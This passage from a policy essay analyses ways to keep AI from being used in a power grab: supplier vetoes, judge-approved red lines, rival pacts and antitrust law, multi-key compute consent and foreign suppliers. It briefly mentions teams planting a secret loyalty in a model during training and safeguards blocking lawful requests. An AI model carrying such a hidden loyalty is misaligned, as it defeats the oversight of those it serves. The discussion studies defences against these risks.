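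A company may also hesitate to use a right it has. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post about OpenAI's agreement, asks whether OpenAI would walk away if it saw a 50% or even 20% chance of losing in court, when losing could mean owing very large damages. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, notes that walking away is OpenAI's only means of making the government comply.

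Civilian agencies nearly went further than the Pentagon. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have stopped AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. A standard clause that removes a supplier's contractual veto leaves that veto worth little. The March version sought an "irrevocable" licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose (Venable, 2026). After companies objected, the agency retreated from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

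Tillipman thinks the technical safeguards in OpenAI's agreement may protect more than its wording does, because they can block a request as it arrives. But if the safeguards block something lawful, it is unclear whether they or the "any lawful use" term prevails. Altman has said the government tolerates the safeguards because it wants good models. He expects at least one competitor to offer models without them.

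The most useful clause would let the company suspend a listed use first and argue with the government afterwards, which reverses the usual order. No army would accept this for weapons in the middle of a battle, but it is more reasonable for domestic surveillance, where a few days' delay seldom leads to deaths. The government's half of the veto, which covers a company's own dangerous projects, matters when the person seizing power heads the company. It should be easier to enforce, because a government can send inspectors and police.

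### Limits that depend on a judge or a legislature

A company can also publish in advance what it will refuse to do, and let a public body decide whether the conditions for refusal are met. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written for Google by a researcher who has since left Google DeepMind, is a detailed proposal of this kind. It would forbid using the company's AI to profile individuals from bulk data unless they are already specific subjects of investigation. If the person is in the United States, a judge would have to approve each case. Approval for a whole group would not be enough, and neither would citing national security without a judge's order.

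If an elected leader used a valid emergency law to order the surveillance of journalists, under the framework the company would ask for a judge's order naming each journalist and suspend the service without one. It wouldn't have to decide whether the leader was a tyrant. This largely answers the accountability objection, because the company only insists that a public official decide whether to allow the surveillance.

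The framework also deals with installed copies. Sensitive work would have to run in the company's cloud, where the company could monitor and suspend the service. For closed networks, the company would supply models only after removing their ability to choose targets or profile people. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check how the armed forces used the weapons-related systems.

Most of the proposal's weaknesses are in the company's internal oversight. A seven-member board would review the contracts but could not block them. If the chief executive overruled the board, the company's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report, which could come too late to stop a coup. The rules also exempt ordinary cloud computing, so a ministry could rent processors and run another developer's model on them. No major cloud company had adopted anything comparable when the author wrote the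 proposal.

Written triggers for refusal change the error rates. Suppose they cut a company's wrong refusals from 5% to 1%, but also cut its correct refusals from 80% to 60% because a usurper can stay just within their wording. Three sole suppliers would then stop a power grab 94% of the time and wrongly block about 3% of legitimate orders instead of 14%. Triggers help even more where companies compete. If three rivals each interpret their own rules, all three refuse a real power grab only 22% of the time. If one court ruling settles the question for all of them, that rises to 60%.

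The outcome then depends on the court, which may be slow or packed with the usurper's allies. It may also sit in secret, as the court in Yahoo's case did, so other companies don't know it has ruled. A trigger that anyone can check, such as a certified election result or the date a term of office ends, avoids some of these problems but covers fewer cases.

Rozenshtein and Duffy would rather have Congress write the limits. Congress could restrict which AI systems the military may buy and specify what companies must or must not build into them. A law binds every supplier, so the government couldn't get around it by switching companies, the problem that made Anthropic's refusal ineffective. A company that follows the law also can't reasonably be accused of making policy. Forethought notes that Congress could put such rules in the defence and intelligence bills it passes every year. It also notes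 that only a Pentagon directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. A usurper could still ignore the law, but the companies would then be refusing a clearly illegal order.

### Promises not to replace a punished rival

The employees' open letter in February asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. A firmer version would be for each developer to promise, before any dispute, not to take over work that a competitor lost by refusing to assist with abuses on an agreed list. If each rival had an 80% chance of keeping its promise, above the earlier threshold of 71%, joining a refusal would be worthwhile for a company with two rivals, unless the government offered better terms for the replacement contract.

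American competition law is an obstacle to a joint refusal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without asking whether they did any good. The nearest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In September 1983, about 90% of the hundred or so private lawyers who regularly defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts stopped taking new cases to demand higher fees. Within ten days, officials believed the courts were close to collapse, and after two weeks the city raised the fees.

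The case suggests that joint refusals can work. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, so the strikers could in theory be replaced, and up to 13 of the regulars kept working. The city still gave in because the remaining lawyers couldn't handle the workload. If AI companies have little spare capacity, a joint refusal might similarly work even if some of them don't take part.

Legally, the case is discouraging. The Supreme Court held that the lawyers' boycott was illegal and that its social benefits were no defence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) discusses an earlier case, about engineers, in which the court also rejected the argument that price competition was unsafe. But the court distinguished the lawyers from the civil rights campaigners whose boycott it had protected in 1982. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the difference was that the campaigners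 wanted equal rights, while the lawyers wanted more money for themselves.

A pact among AI companies would fall somewhere between the two. Its members would give up income to prevent an abuse, which resembles the civil rights boycott. But they would also be competitors agreeing not to bid against one another, and a pact that protected Anthropic's contracts would protect Anthropic's revenue. A narrow pact against helping to overturn an election seems much easier to defend than one that insists on better contract terms. Still, no company can be sure that defense would succeed, because the court added that every joint refusal to deal expresses some message and that this alone doesn't excuse it.

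Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, analyses a similar question, whether developers may agree to pause work on a dangerous model. The answers carry over reasonably well:

| Form of commitment | Felstead's view of a pause | The equivalent for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little risk | Separate published limits |
| Binding agreement between rivals | Considerable risk | A pact not to replace one another |
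| Separate agreements with a shared outside auditor | In between; arguable | An outside body announces when the limits apply |
| Legal requirement | No violation | A statute forbidding the sale |

The promise most likely to hold is a binding agreement between rivals that sets penalties for giving in. Those penalties could defeat the bribes in Dal Bó's model, but the agreement also carries the most risk under competition law. It is legally safer for each company to publish its own limits, but a company can drop these at any time. Forethought suggests that employees make individual pledges instead, which it thinks would avoid the competition problem. Their employers would then have to worry about losing staff who are very hard to replace.

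Companies planning a pact against a usurper could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the pact under antitrust law. Singh, writing about the consortium through which Anthropic shared its Mythos model, describes the business review letters in which the department answers such questions. It issued several faster than usual during the Covid pandemic. But a letter doesn't rule out a later prosecution, and the department works for the president. State attorneys general and private companies can also sue. The pact would be safest if Congress exempted it from antitrust law before it was needed.

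### Computing that needs several people's consent

Davidson and colleagues want orders to military AI to pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Forethought also proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person may command, and restricting where weapons can operate so that they are harder to use at home. Shared approval could also apply to large computing jobs. For example, a job above a certain size might run only if two of three keyholders (the supplier, a court and a legislative committee) agreed.

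This answers the accountability objection better than a company's veto does, because the supplier can't stop anything alone. It also matches the favourable row of the error-rate table, where requiring two refusals out of three stops nine power grabs in ten and hardly any legitimate orders. But those figures depend on each keyholder refusing a real power grab 80% of the time. A president who appoints two of the keyholders and then attempts a power grab may already have the two approvals the job needs.

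Getting consent takes time, so missile defence and similar systems would need an exemption, and a usurper would try to pass off other work as exempt. The scheme also covers only machines that can enforce it. A cloud company could build the check into the software that assigns its chips, but chips in the government's own data centre would run without it unless the chip maker had built in a lock, which Nvidia refuses to do.

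Shared consent is more practical inside an AI company. Davidson and colleagues suggest that nobody should be able to use a model without safeguards unless several people approve, and that different teams should control different stages of training, so that no single team can plant a secret loyalty. They also propose storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. If a separate cloud company held one of the copies, it could refuse to run a version that didn't match, whereas an AI company that ran its models on its own cloud would be checking itself.

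### Suppliers in several countries

A president can't easily arrest the managers of a foreign company. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest spreading AI development and chip supply across several countries, or sharing decisions by treaty. Their model for a treaty is the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage work on nuclear weapons.

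Where the companies sit in the stack matters more than how many countries they come from, because a company, foreign or domestic, adds a veto only if it has no substitute. Felstead describes Taiwan's TSMC as having a near monopoly over advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML as having one over the most advanced machines for making them. So the United States already depends on foreign suppliers that it can't replace. But they can withhold only future chips, and a usurper whose data centres were already full could wait out a refusal to supply more.

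Foreign supply mostly weakens refusals at the model layer. Duffy counts five major Chinese models released in about a month early in 2026, most of them widely available and easy to adapt. A president whose American suppliers had all refused could download one of these. Its developer might not want to refuse, and could not do so once the model had been downloaded.

Foreign suppliers also answer to their own governments, as the International Criminal Court found with Microsoft, and American export rules can cut off foreign clouds that depend on American chips. A foreign company's veto over an elected government is even harder to justify than a domestic company's, because the country's legislature can't change the law that governs the foreign company. Allied countries could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of events, such as the cancellation of an election, that would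 let their companies stop service. They would have to trust one another not to use the list in an ordinary trade dispute.
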